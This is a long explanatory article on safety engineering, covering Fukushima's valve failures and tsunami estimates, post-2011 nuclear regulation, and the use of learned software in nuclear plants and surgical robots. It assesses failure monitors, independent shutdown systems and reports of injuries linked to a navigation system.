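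The regulator concluded that valves 2A and 2B, outside the containment, had closed and that 1B and 4B, inside it, had probably stayed open. It could not determine the positions of 1A and 4A because the records do not show which power supply failed first. The state of the reactor's emergency cooling therefore depended on the order in which water reached a few switchboards, and no specification of the valves had described that order.

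Sixteen months before the tsunami, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommended in a report that nuclear plants check their safety logic for undesirable actions after a loss of power. Its examples came from other systems, such as the relief valves at Forsmark, but an engineer applying the advice to Unit 1 would have had reason to look at the rupture circuit. The agency also noted that plants generally considered the loss of more than one DC division not credible and had no procedures for it.

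### A tsunami that engineers had calculated

TEPCO did have an estimate of the flood. When the government licensed Unit 1 in 1966, the design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that relied on historical earthquakes. The method assumed no great tsunami earthquake on the stretch of the offshore trench facing Fukushima because none had been recorded there.

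The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the local sea-level datum. TEPCO later estimated that the 2011 tsunami was about 13 metres high, and it flooded the area around the main buildings of those units to a depth of between 1.5 and 5.5 metres.

In July 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench, with a probability of about 20 per cent over 30 years. In 2008, engineers working for TEPCO applied this assessment to Fukushima Daiichi and calculated a maximum tsunami height of 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assessment, asked the civil engineers' society to study it, and left the plant's defences unchanged. Meanwhile, geologists had traced sand from a tsunami in the year 869 well inland of the modern coast. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before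 the tsunami.

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether this made the disaster legally foreseeable. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages, but the Tokyo High Court reversed the order in June 2025. In the criminal case, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives in March 2025. The courts were deciding personal liability, which requires more than a hazard's appearance in a calculation. From an engineering standpoint, the 2008 result shows that the search for hazards had worked, but TEPCO had no rule for how much evidence should make it act while experts still disagreed.

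The flood was so destructive because the diesel generators, switchboards and batteries stood low enough for it to disable them all at once. A better estimate of the wave would probably have prevented this accident, but it would not have removed that weakness. TEPCO has since acknowledged that it did not plan enough for external events that could cause several failures at once. Two other reactors on the site, Units 5 and 6, stood on higher ground. One of Unit 6's generators survived, and the operators used it to bring both reactors under control.

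### Design extension conditions and portable equipment

Nuclear safety relies on defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. Okamoto explains in *Discussion on Station Blackout* (2021) that each layer exists because the one before it may fail. Before 2011, regulators set strict requirements up to the design basis and left much of what lay beyond it to voluntary measures. In 2012 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) formally included part of what lay beyond the design basis in its design standard, as "design extension conditions". These are accidents that are more severe than the design basis, or involve more simultaneous failures, but that designers must still analyse and prepare for. A typical case is the loss of all AC power. Designers may use realistic assumptions for these accidents instead of the deliberately pessimistic ones that apply within the design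 basis.

This covers more conditions, but somebody still has to choose which ones go on the list. Portable equipment depends less on that choice, because a pump on a trailer can put water into a reactor whether a flood, a fire or a surge stopped the installed pumps. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing all AC power and their normal access to cooling water at the same time. The industry responded with a three-stage strategy called FLEX. Operators first rely on installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, then connect portable pumps and generators kept at the site, and finally receive more equipment from depots in Memphis and Phoenix, which are meant to deliver within 24 hours.

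The equipment also works only under certain conditions. It must survive whatever disabled the plant, and workers must be able to reach it, move it through debris and find an undamaged connection. Most portable pumps work only at low pressure, so operators must first let steam out of the reactor through valves that usually need DC power. They also need enough time. At Unit 1, the Investigation Committee thought the reactor vessel might have been damaged from about 20:07, four and a half hours after the flood, but fire engines did not begin pumping in water until early the next morning.

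American planning guidance assumes that a plant's batteries and DC circuits will survive because they are in protected buildings, and that they will keep instruments and valves working during the first stage. This assumption is the most telling because Unit 1 lost both its batteries and its DC circuits. Plants have instructions for taking readings with portable meters and operating some equipment by hand, but a crew without DC power would have much less time and information than the main plan provides for.

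By 2026 most of these requirements had been in place for years. Since 2013 Japan's regulator has required portable generators and pumps, as well as new assessments of earthquakes and tsunamis, at existing reactors as well as new ones. European regulators agreed on common requirements for design extension in 2014 and updated them in 2020. The IAEA revised its standard in 2016. Sweden went beyond portable equipment, requiring every reactor operating after 2020 to have an independent core cooling system with its own power and water. This directly addresses the problem at Forsmark, where the surge reached all four trains.

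In the United States, the NRC turned its order into a permanent rule in 2019. Its staff had proposed also requiring plants to deal with floods and earthquakes that newer studies showed to be worse than the original design basis. The commissioners voted three to two to leave out that requirement and consider such hazards plant by plant. Supporters of the change saw no need for a blanket requirement when the staff were already reviewing each site, while the two dissenters thought the change abandoned a central lesson of Fukushima. A presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole and issue final rules by November 2026, so the 2019 requirements may change.

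## Artificial intelligence in the operation of nuclear plants

The protection systems at Forsmark and Fukushima followed rules that engineers had written and could later inspect. Software that learns from examples has no such rules. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the output fits the examples, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the software will do in every condition. By the end of 2026, staff at most American reactors used some software of this kind to search and draft documents. In one experiment, a learned controller had also adjusted the power of a small research reactor, with a separate safety system that could override it.

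### Searching records at working plants

Vendors offered AI tools to nearly all of the 94 American power reactors in 2026, and most plants accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The tools are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and write prose. According to the article, the two main products "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

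A nuclear plant has to record how it deals with every defect, from a cracked pavement to a fault in the reactor. Nuclearn, a start-up with more than 65 American partners, sells software that searches these records for how staff solved similar problems. Its main rival is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Atomic Canyon (2026), a Californian company, developed NIVA with three industry bodies and made it available to the whole North American nuclear fleet in August. NIVA answers questions in plain language and cites the record behind each answer. It also searches reports of past events by meaning, so it can find relevant reports that use different words from the query.

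Such a search addresses a weakness that mattered at Three Mile Island, where the lessons of Davis-Besse had not reached the crew. It would have done little for the crew that morning, because Edward Frederick cut the injection within five minutes of the first fault and had no reason to think he should look anything up. But it could have helped the people who wrote the procedures and trained the operators, if the collection had included the engineers' internal warnings. A reader can use the citations to check the reports that the software found, but not to tell whether it missed one.

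Operators describe modest aims for these tools. Constellation Energy, which has 26 reactors and tested NIVA, says it is exploring how they can help employees find and apply existing knowledge. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) uses an earlier Atomic Canyon product at Diablo Canyon in California. The Markup (2025) reported that a PG&E manager called it a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker", and estimated that staff spent 15,000 hours a year searching records, roughly the work of seven or eight people. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, said in the same article that he did not want AI running a nuclear plant at present. He said in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that the software should help workers and never replace them.

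Keeping the models away from the controls removes the most direct way for them to cause harm. A person can still act on a wrong answer, and that becomes more likely as the questions concern the equipment more directly. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting function to guide staff through technical problems and planned to start testing it in late 2026. If it directs a technician to the wrong valve, keeping the software disconnected from the valve will do little to prevent the mistake.

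### Prometheus, from autonomous reactor to software platform

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) is the US government's main centre for reactor research. In January 2026 its director, John Wagner, told a House subcommittee that a project called PROMETHEUS would demonstrate an autonomous reactor "designed, analyzed, manufactured, and operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention". The trade magazine POWER quoted this passage and reported that he also promised to complete the work up to five times faster. Elsewhere in the *Testimony of Dr. John C. Wagner* (2026), he described AI in reactor operations as an aid to licensed operators, who would keep ultimate responsibility for safety.

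In February Idaho National Laboratory (INL) announced a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA and named two reactors that would supply measurements for checking "digital twins", computer models that imitate a particular reactor. One is a 300-kilowatt research reactor from 1977. The other, a microreactor called MARVEL, should produce 85 kilowatts of electricity. INL noted that MARVEL was not yet operational, and POWER expected it to join the laboratory's small power grid in late 2027 or early 2028. INL did not present either reactor as the one that AI would run.

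In July, the Department of Energy selected the project for $60 million over three years, subject to funding by Congress. By then, Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) described "human-in-the-loop workflows", in which people take part in decisions. The laboratory's project page, *Prometheus* (as of October 2026), presents a software platform for designing, licensing, building and operating reactors. "Autonomous operations" now means that the software monitors a plant, detects anomalies and recommends actions under human oversight. The laboratory has built a prototype and plans a production version by March 2027.

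On that page, INL does not name a reactor for the software to control, state limits on what the software may do, or describe an independent shutdown system. Software that only gives advice can perhaps do without these, since the plant keeps its existing controls, but an autonomous reactor would need all three, and a regulator would ask about them first. The January plan may remain the long-term aim, but INL has not yet published the details needed to judge it.

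### A learned controller at Purdue

Another INL project used a learned controller on a real reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes the experiment at PUR1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Computers in Idaho calculated how far to move an auxiliary control rod and sent the instructions through a cloud service in Virginia. Control rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, so inserting a rod lowers the power and withdrawing it raises the power.

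The team first controlled Purdue's reactor with a conventional digital control loop, which measures the power, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. They then added a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. The model ran inside software that simulates the reactor's physics. The controllers reduced small fluctuations in power and kept the reactor steady without anyone moving the control rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could override the controllers at all times.

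The experiment showed that a learned model could help control a live reactor from another state. INL's announcement gives no figures for how closely either controller held the target, so it is no evidence that the learned one did better. It also mentions no trial with a faulty sensor, a broken connection or another condition missing from the model's training. Steady running at low power is the easiest condition to simulate accurately. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, is the harder test.

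INL is also working on model-predictive control, which makes some of the limits explicit. *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (Agarwal, 2026) lists it among the main features of INL's joint project with Purdue and the equipment maker Curtiss-Wright. The controller uses a model of the plant to predict, faster than real time, the results of various actions. It picks the best sequence that stays within set limits, carries out the first step, takes new measurements and calculates again. Engineers can therefore write "never exceed this temperature" into the calculation. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the prediction, though, and ACORN's options include models learned from data as well as models built from physics.

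An independent shutdown system limits the damage from a bad prediction. In a hypothetical example, a controller holds a reactor at 100 per cent power, but its neutron detector begins to read low. When the detector reads 5 per cent too low, the controller has raised the true power to about 105 per cent while still displaying 100. At 20 per cent too low, the true power would be 125 per cent. A separate detector set to shut the reactor down at 120 per cent would do so before then, whatever kind of software is in control. If the shutdown system shared the faulty detector, it would also read 100 and never act.

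The protection system must also measure the quantity that becomes unsafe. In a large core, total power can look normal while one region overheats, so the shutdown system needs more than a limit on total power. Engineers can leave the learned controller's behaviour partly unspecified, but they must still specify the plant's dangerous states and fit instruments that detect them.

### How regulators treat software they cannot fully test

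American regulators faced a version of this problem long before they considered AI, with common-cause failures in digital protection systems. Since 1993 the NRC has asked applicants to assume that the software fails in every train at once, because no applicant can prove that complex software is free of errors. Applicants calculate what would happen if the digital system failed during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the consequences exceed the limits, the plant must have different equipment that can do the job and is unlikely to share the error. The control room also needs displays and manual controls that do not depend on the same computers. In 2023 the commissioners gave applicants the alternative of using risk estimates to justify other measures.

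This approach suits learned software fairly well, because nobody has to know why the software failed. It works best when a failed system does nothing. Unwanted action is harder to analyse, as at Forsmark, where the safety logic opened relief valves when the plant did not need it to. A system that can open or close twenty valves can do nothing in only one way, but it can make more than a million combinations of wrong movements, even ignoring timing. The simplest remedy is to give a learned controller very few things to move, as at PUR1, where it could move only one auxiliary rod.

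In a joint paper of September 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators advise developers of AI to consider both how much autonomy the software has and how serious its failure would be. Engineers have no accepted way to calculate how often an AI component will fail, so the regulators favour designs in which the rest of the system can tolerate its failure. The paper is non-binding guidance, but it is consistent with the older policy on digital systems. Under both, a developer could not rely on good test results alone where a failure could release radiation.

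### Reactors designed to need no operator

Designers can also make safety depend less on software and people. Kairos Power, an American developer, uses fuel that withstands up to 1,600°C and cools it with molten salt. The company testified to the Senate that its design removes the heat left after shutdown without electrical power or operator action. If the design works as described, the reactor reaches a safe state even if neither the controller nor the crew acts.

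Passive cooling works only under certain conditions. The isolation condensers at Fukushima circulated water without pumps, but their valves closed when the control circuits lost power, which could stop the circulation. An engineer reviewing a passive design therefore has to check what could block the flow of heat, including the automatic systems meant to protect the plant.

The NRC addressed these designs in Part 53, its licensing rules for new kinds of reactor, which it proposed in October 2024 and completed in March 2026. As proposed, the rules create a separate class for plants that can keep radiation within the limits in every accident analysed without human action, and whose safety features human error cannot disable. Whether a plant meets the first condition depends on a list of accidents that people have drawn up. The owner of a plant in this class could train and test its operators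 under an approved programme, whereas the NRC examines and licenses operators individually at other plants. Someone would still have to monitor the reactor and be able to shut it down.

### Staff costs and automated paperwork

The economic case for automation is strongest for small reactors. *Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (Agarwal, 2025) describes microreactors for remote communities with "little to no on-site staff". Filling one post around the clock takes about five people. If they cost a million dollars a year together, an invented but plausible figure, and plants run 93 per cent of the time, the post adds about 12 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour at a 1,000-megawatt plant and about 25 dollars at a 5-megawatt plant. The operator of a microreactor with a conventional control room crew would struggle to sell electricity at a competitive price.

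Automation may also improve safety at older and larger plants. In his testimony, Wagner pointed to software that detects when components are wearing out and flags unusual readings before conventional alarms sound. Argonne National Laboratory has developed a diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, that it hopes to offer to both new and existing plants, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Slashdot quoted in April 2025. Such software can detect a combination of readings that no procedure describes, which would have been useful at Three Mile Island. But it can also add false alarms. If it checks a thousand signals every minute and raises one false alarm per million checks, the crew gets one or two a day.

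Some officials want to go much further. Rian Bahran, who is responsible for reactors at the Department of Energy, told an IAEA symposium in December 2025 how AI might run future plants. One of his slides put human intervention at less than five per cent during normal operations. In 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, a critic called this use of AI more dangerous than any advertised before. Bahran's figure covers only normal operations, which designers can specify best. Human judgement mattered most in abnormal conditions, as at Fukushima, and a crew that intervenes so rarely will have little practice when it has to act.

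AI already helps write the documents used to show that a plant is safe. Jackson Harter, an INL scientist, built models that the NRC uses to evaluate a new reactor in Wyoming. He says in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that AI can get a draft "between 70 and 90% of the way there". An expert has to examine the draft and remains responsible for it. Harter argues that faster drafting leaves engineers more time to develop and test the safety measures themselves. In a related project at the University of Wyoming, a language model will pass data between established physics programs and catch common errors, but it will not invent methods or make decisions.

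In a report the AI Now Institute published in 2025, the safety specialists Guerra and Khlaaf object to AI-written licensing documents for reasons beyond accuracy. They see licensing as a process of working out how a plant could fail, and the documents as a record of that work. An engineer may notice a missing valve or an optimistic assumption while writing a hazard assessment. Correcting a fluent draft makes the engineer more likely to check only what is already written and miss hazards the draft leaves out.

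Harter's safeguard, expert review, is necessary but doesn't fully answer this objection. A draft based on earlier applications will be most reliable where the new plant resembles the old ones, but engineers most need to look for unfamiliar hazards in new reactor designs. Developers could keep much of the saving by having engineers complete the hazard analysis, the structured search for ways the plant could cause harm, before a model writes anything. The model could then format the results, trace references and look for contradictions. If the regulator's reviewers also use AI, they would do better to choose a different model from the applicant's, because two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same things.

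## Surgical robots and navigation systems

Surgeons directly control nearly all the robots in operating theatres, so a trained person is already in charge when a patient's body differs from what the makers expected. Researchers are now training robots to do parts of operations themselves. In 2025 one robot clipped and cut pig gallbladders on a laboratory bench, and in 2026 another removed the appendixes of three live rabbits. Surgeons already use navigation systems with machine-learning software on human patients.

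### Who controls the robot

In a typical robotic operation, the surgeon sits at a console and watches video from an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera. Mechanical arms beside the patient hold the instruments and copy the surgeon's hand movements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises these machines, does not consider them true robots because they cannot perform surgery "without direct human control" (*Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*).

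Published ratings of surgical robots' autonomy largely agree, although their scales differ. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, puts most commercial systems at Level 0, or no autonomy. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, whose scale starts at Level 1, puts 86 per cent of FDA-cleared surgical robots at that level, 6 per cent at Level 3 and none at Levels 4 or 5. Some of the more independent robots cut bone along a plan that the surgeon approves before the operation. The plan still fits when the cutting starts because bone keeps its shape and a surgeon can fix it in place.

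The regulator leaves unforeseen conditions to the surgeon. Its rules for MIRA, a small surgical robot, require the maker to train users in "handling during unexpected events or emergencies" and to supply only hospitals that make sure their surgeons complete the training (reproduced in Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System*).

### Why soft tissue is hard to specify

Internal anatomy varies between patients. An artery may branch in an unusual place, and scars from an earlier operation can join organs that are normally separate. A scan shows some of this beforehand, but soft tissue moves as the patient breathes and changes shape as the surgeon pulls and cuts it.

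*Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (Fan, Eagleson and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier program for guiding a suction tool. The program found flowing blood by detecting motion, on the assumption that only fluids and instruments move. That assumption holds on a laboratory bench but fails in a living patient, whose breathing also moves the tissue.

One research team built a robot that treats a bleeding spleen while a person supervises. Software marks the pooled blood in the camera image and estimates where the wound is, assuming that the wound is roughly elliptical and lies horizontally across the image. One arm sucks the blood away, and the other draws a metal hook along the wound, passing an electric current that heats the tissue and seals the wound. The team tested the robot on seven cuts in pig spleens, through which they pumped artificial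 blood made with egg white, and it treated 82.9 per cent of the bleeding surface on average. A supervisor could turn the camera to make a wound look horizontal, but a spleen torn in a car crash may not have a single elliptical wound.

Bleeding makes it dangerous for a surgical robot to stop during an operation. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that bleeding causes 20 to 32 per cent of deaths within 30 days of surgery. If a robot stops halfway through sealing a wound, the patient keeps bleeding and the blood hides the wound from the camera. Stopping is therefore safe only if a surgeon can take over at once.

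### A robot trained to correct itself

Designers cannot list every way a gripper might miss its target, so Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained a robot to recover from its misses. They used a da Vinci, which hospitals use widely, for one stage of gallbladder removal. This stage takes 17 steps, in which the robot has to grip the gallbladder, put clips on the duct and the artery, and cut both.

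The software consists of two policies, which in robotics are programs that turn camera and sensor data into the next action. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy processes the five latest endoscope pictures every three seconds and issues instructions in words. The low-level policy uses an instruction, along with pictures from the endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists, to generate about two seconds of movement.

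Each time, the high-level policy produces a task instruction, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and a corrective instruction, such as moving the left gripper closer. It also sets a flag that selects which one the low-level policy receives. Suppose the gripper closes just short of the gallbladder. The next images show that the gripper is empty, so the flag switches to the corrective instruction and the arm moves a little. Once the gripper is in the right place, the flag switches back and the robot tries the grip again.

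The researchers trained both policies on recordings of people operating the robot. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* and the project page, *SRT-H* (2025), give different counts, between 16,000 and 18,000 short sequences. In some recordings, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, with a missed grip or misaligned grippers, and then showed how to recover. Recordings of smooth operations alone would have contained few such recoveries.

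Recovering from errors matters more as a procedure gets longer. If each step succeeded 99 per cent of the time and any failure ended the operation, a robot would complete all 17 steps about 84 per cent of the time. If it could recover from nine in ten failures, the figure would rise to about 98 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show why Kim and colleagues put so much effort into correcting small errors.

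The correction method in *SRT-H* resembles the symptom-based procedures that nuclear plants adopted after Three Mile Island. A gripper may miss because the tissue slipped, the arm moved imprecisely or the gallbladder has an odd shape, but nobody has to list these causes because the same small movement corrects the miss in every case. However, the corrections come from 18 kinds of movement, and a torn artery needs more than a small movement of one arm.

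The high-level policy correctly predicted the next step 97 per cent of the time and whether a correction was needed 95 per cent of the time, but it chose the right correction only 70 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent rate was probably good enough because a wrong nudge wastes only a few seconds before the next instruction, but no later instruction can reverse a cut through the wrong tube.

In the test, the robot completed all 17 steps on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. People loaded the clips and changed the tools but did not otherwise intervene. The gallbladders differed from one another, so this is evidence that the robot can cope with some variation in anatomy. The robot was about 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon. In a separate trial, the researchers added red dye to imitate blood. The training recordings had not included this dye, but the robot still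 performed well.

The dye tested whether the robot could handle an unfamiliar colour, but not whether it could handle a vessel that keeps bleeding. All eight gallbladders had been removed from the animals, so the robot did not face the bleeding, breathing movements or blocked views of surgery on a living body. The test also covered only part of the operation, and a robot that fails nearly one time in three could still succeed eight times in a row.

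### Appendectomies on live rabbits

Yee, Oh and colleagues (September 2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested a learned policy in living animals. Training data are scarce because surgeons still do most keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments, and nobody records how the instruments move. The team, based mainly at Seoul National University, fixed small sensors to ordinary instruments and recorded surgeons operating on four live rabbits, which produced 849 usable demonstrations totalling 135 minutes.

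They trained a policy on these recordings and ran it on four other rabbits in one day. Two robot arms held the instruments, which passed into the abdomen through narrow tubes called trocars. One instrument grips and lifts the appendix, and the other closes on it and cuts it with an electric current. The surgeon positioned the instruments, handed control to the policy and pressed a key to select the phase of the operation. The surgeon could take back control at any moment.

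The policy completed three of the four operations, in about 34, 17 and 15 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, the left arm started in an awkward joint position, and a joint-limit check stopped it before the policy could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive and apparently healthy a week later.

The fourth operation involved a condition that the training data could not have contained. The surgeons had made the recordings with handheld instruments, so the recordings contained no information about a robot's joints. A robot arm can hold an instrument in the same place with its joints in several arrangements, some of which leave it little room to move. The check worked because engineers know each joint's limits, whatever operation the arm is performing.

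Before each run, the surgeon compared six measurements of the starting position with their range in the training demonstrations. In two of the three successful operations, two of the six measurements fell outside that range. A starting position outside the training range is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not mean the policy will fail.

The team also set rules for the entry point and the electric current. Each instrument has to pivot where it enters the body, or it will pull on the abdominal wall. The robot would stop if the shaft moved more than 5 millimetres from that point, and under the policy's control it never moved more than 0.84 millimetres. The current could switch on only if the policy requested it strongly enough and twice in succession, with the cutting jaws closed, the system armed and an operator's safety switch allowing it. The jaws were closed as required in every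 recorded sample. Because these rules don't depend on anatomy, they apply to any rabbit, but they also don't check whether the jaws have closed on the appendix or on something else.

### When the camera changes

The surgeon had to supply the phase because a second model, meant to identify it from the video, failed. During the live operations, that model's output matched the surgeon's judgement on only 24.6 per cent of steps, about the rate expected from picking one of the four phases at random. The policy cannot identify the phase itself because it uses only the last fifth of a second of observations, which is not enough to determine whether to lift the appendix or cut it.

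Yee and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, because the endoscope used in these operations produced images unlike those in the training recordings. A surgeon would adapt quickly to a different endoscope, and no list of surgical complications would include such a change. The model still named a phase at every step, as it would have with familiar images.

An earlier trial on a rabbit cadaver had shown the same weakness. After a median of 10.6 seconds, the model classified the operation as being in its last phase and kept that classification. The designers had allowed the model only to move forward through the phases, because the phases of an appendectomy occur in a fixed order. This rule describes the operation correctly, but it also kept the model from going back after it wrongly jumped ahead.

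In simulations, the policy lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaws on tissue without a violation in 81 per cent of runs when given the correct phase. The rate fell to 25 per cent when a model trained on video of the demonstrations supplied the phase. The policy therefore relied heavily on the surgeon's keypress to identify the phase, and "three of four completed" reflects the performance of the policy and the surgeon together.

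### Better predictions, more violations

The team chose their policy's design in a simulator, where they could compare two ways of judging it. The first measured prediction error, the average difference between the movements a policy predicts and those the surgeon made in recordings kept out of training. The second let the policy control simulated instruments and counted violations, which were runs where the shaft moved more than 10 millimetres from the entry point. In one comparison, the team varied how many layers of a ready-made image-recognition model training could adjust, with sixteen runs for each setting.

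| Layers adjusted | Prediction error | Runs with an entry-point violation | Runs that reached the site and gripped tissue without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Prediction error fell with each added layer, but violations rose from 1 of 16 runs to 11 of 16. The policy with the lowest error was also the least safe in the table.

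A likely reason is that in the recordings a surgeon has always just moved the instrument to a sensible place, whereas in the simulator the policy must continue from wherever its own last movement left the instrument. A small error can lead to a view that no recording contains, where the next movement is less reliable and the error grows. A test on recordings cannot reveal this distribution shift because the policy's own movements cause it.

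Counting violations alone would also have been misleading, because a policy that never moves has no violations. One general model for medical robots had violations in only 12 per cent of runs, but it never closed the jaws on tissue. The team therefore chose the policy that most often completed the approach without a violation, which was the one with a single layer adjusted.

Sixteen runs per setting give only rough percentages, but the difference between one violation and eleven is too large to be due to chance. The simulator seems useful for ranking designs, which is how the team used it, but it is less reliable for predicting real failure rates. It gave the organs a typical stiffness rather than one matched to the specimen, and the chosen policy had violations in three of its sixteen simulated runs but none in about 18 minutes on cadavers or in the live rabbits.

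Yee and colleagues had also recorded 533 demonstrations on cadavers, but training on these first made almost no difference once all the live recordings were available. They conclude that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue, though the result supports only the narrower conclusion that cadaver recordings add little to a good set of live ones. It is still a reason not to assume that *SRT-H*'s results on removed organs would carry over to patients.

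### Detecting failure without a list of failures

A separate monitor could stop a policy that has gone wrong, but failures are rare and varied, so engineers have few examples to train the monitor on. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, submitted July 2026) describes a monitor trained only on successful operations. It learns how the camera picture normally changes after the robot receives a given command. For instance, if the robot closes its gripper on a needle and moves up, the needle should move up too. The monitor scores how far the actual picture departs from the expected one and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

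The team set the threshold for each task at the highest score from 19 successful runs of the policy. If a new successful run is of the same kind, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 20. This calculation requires no assumption about what failures look like. But because it assumes that the new run resembles the earlier ones, a patient with unusual anatomy could set off alarms even when the operation is going well.

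The researchers tested the monitor on four tasks, two simulated and two on a real da Vinci research robot with synthetic tissue. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor detected 306 of 320 failures (95.6 per cent) and raised false alarms in two of 80 successful runs (2.5 per cent). When they repeated the training from different random starting points, the results were slightly worse, averaging 93.4 per cent for detection and 4.7 per cent for false alarms. With a fixed camera view of the whole scene, the monitor detected only 46.2 per cent of failures. The wrist camera gives a close view of the instrument's tip, where most failures begin.

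The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by opening the gripper or adding blood to the picture. The other 90 were mistakes the policy made on its own. With the wrist camera, the monitor detected 98.7 per cent of the deliberate failures but 87.8 per cent of the policy's own mistakes. It was weakest on position errors, such as a ring not quite lined up with its post, detecting 82 per cent of them. The figure for the policy's own mistakes is the better guide to performance in use, since nobody chose those failures for the test.

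When failures are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If one run in a hundred failed, the monitor would raise about ten correct alarms and 25 false ones in a thousand runs, and a surgical team might start to ignore them. The monitor also takes an average of 0.98 seconds to respond after a failure begins. The robot arms in the rabbit experiment could move at up to 50 millimetres a second, so they could carry an instrument almost five centimetres in that time. Fixed limits on movement and electric current would still have to protect the patient until the alarm sounded, and the monitor cannot recover from a failure it detects.

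### TruDi and the reports of injured patients

Machine learning has gone further into clinical use for navigation than for control. In sinus surgery, the surgeon works through the nose, close to the eyes, the brain and the arteries that supply it. The TruDi Navigation System shows where the instruments are inside the head. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon selects.

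Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, compared the reports the FDA received before and after AI was added to the system. In the system's first three years or so on the market, without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. These describe at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain through the nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull.

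Two other patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, one of the main arteries to the brain, and both have sued in Texas. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and the navigation system or its AI.

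The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, from fewer than three (eight in three years) to about 25 (100 in roughly four years). The reports do not include the number of operations, so they cannot show whether the rate per operation rose. That rate would not have changed if surgeons had also used the system nine times as often. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report events that they would once have ignored.

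The FDA receives individual reports from manufacturers, hospitals, importers, clinicians and patients, so several may describe the same event, and nobody has necessarily verified their contents. A report that the display was wrong does not show whether the cause was a fault in the learned software, a badly placed sensor, a poor match between the scan and the patient, or a surgeon's misreading.

Integra is right that such reports do not prove a connection, but they do not rule one out. To find out, investigators would need the recorded positions from each operation, the software version in use, and the number of operations with and without the AI functions. They could then compare injury rates and check whether the displayed position was wrong. A wrong position looks the same on the screen as a correct one, so a surgeon may have no reason to stop.

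Reuters also reported that most AI devices can reach the market without trials on patients, because a maker can argue that its product is similar enough to an older one, even if the older one had no AI. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up after job cuts. About 15 of the 40 AI specialists in one key unit were laid off or left in 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the agency, said the FDA was applying the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any others.

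In July 2026 the FDA authorised TESSA, Smith+Nephew's navigation system for keyhole joint surgery (Eydis, 2026, *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*). Cloud software builds a three-dimensional model of the joint from a scan made before the operation, and the system lays the model over the live video. The company used a route for new kinds of device, which does not rely on similarity to an older product.

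### Specifying later changes in advance

Software that learns from data poses another problem for regulators, because makers often want to retrain it on new data after authorisation. A 2025 white paper from SAGES, an American society of surgeons, notes that surgical tools used to be static but now include staplers that sense how far they have compressed the tissue. A maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change to a device. If an AI system improves every few months, its maker would have to either apply constantly or leave an outdated model in use for long periods.

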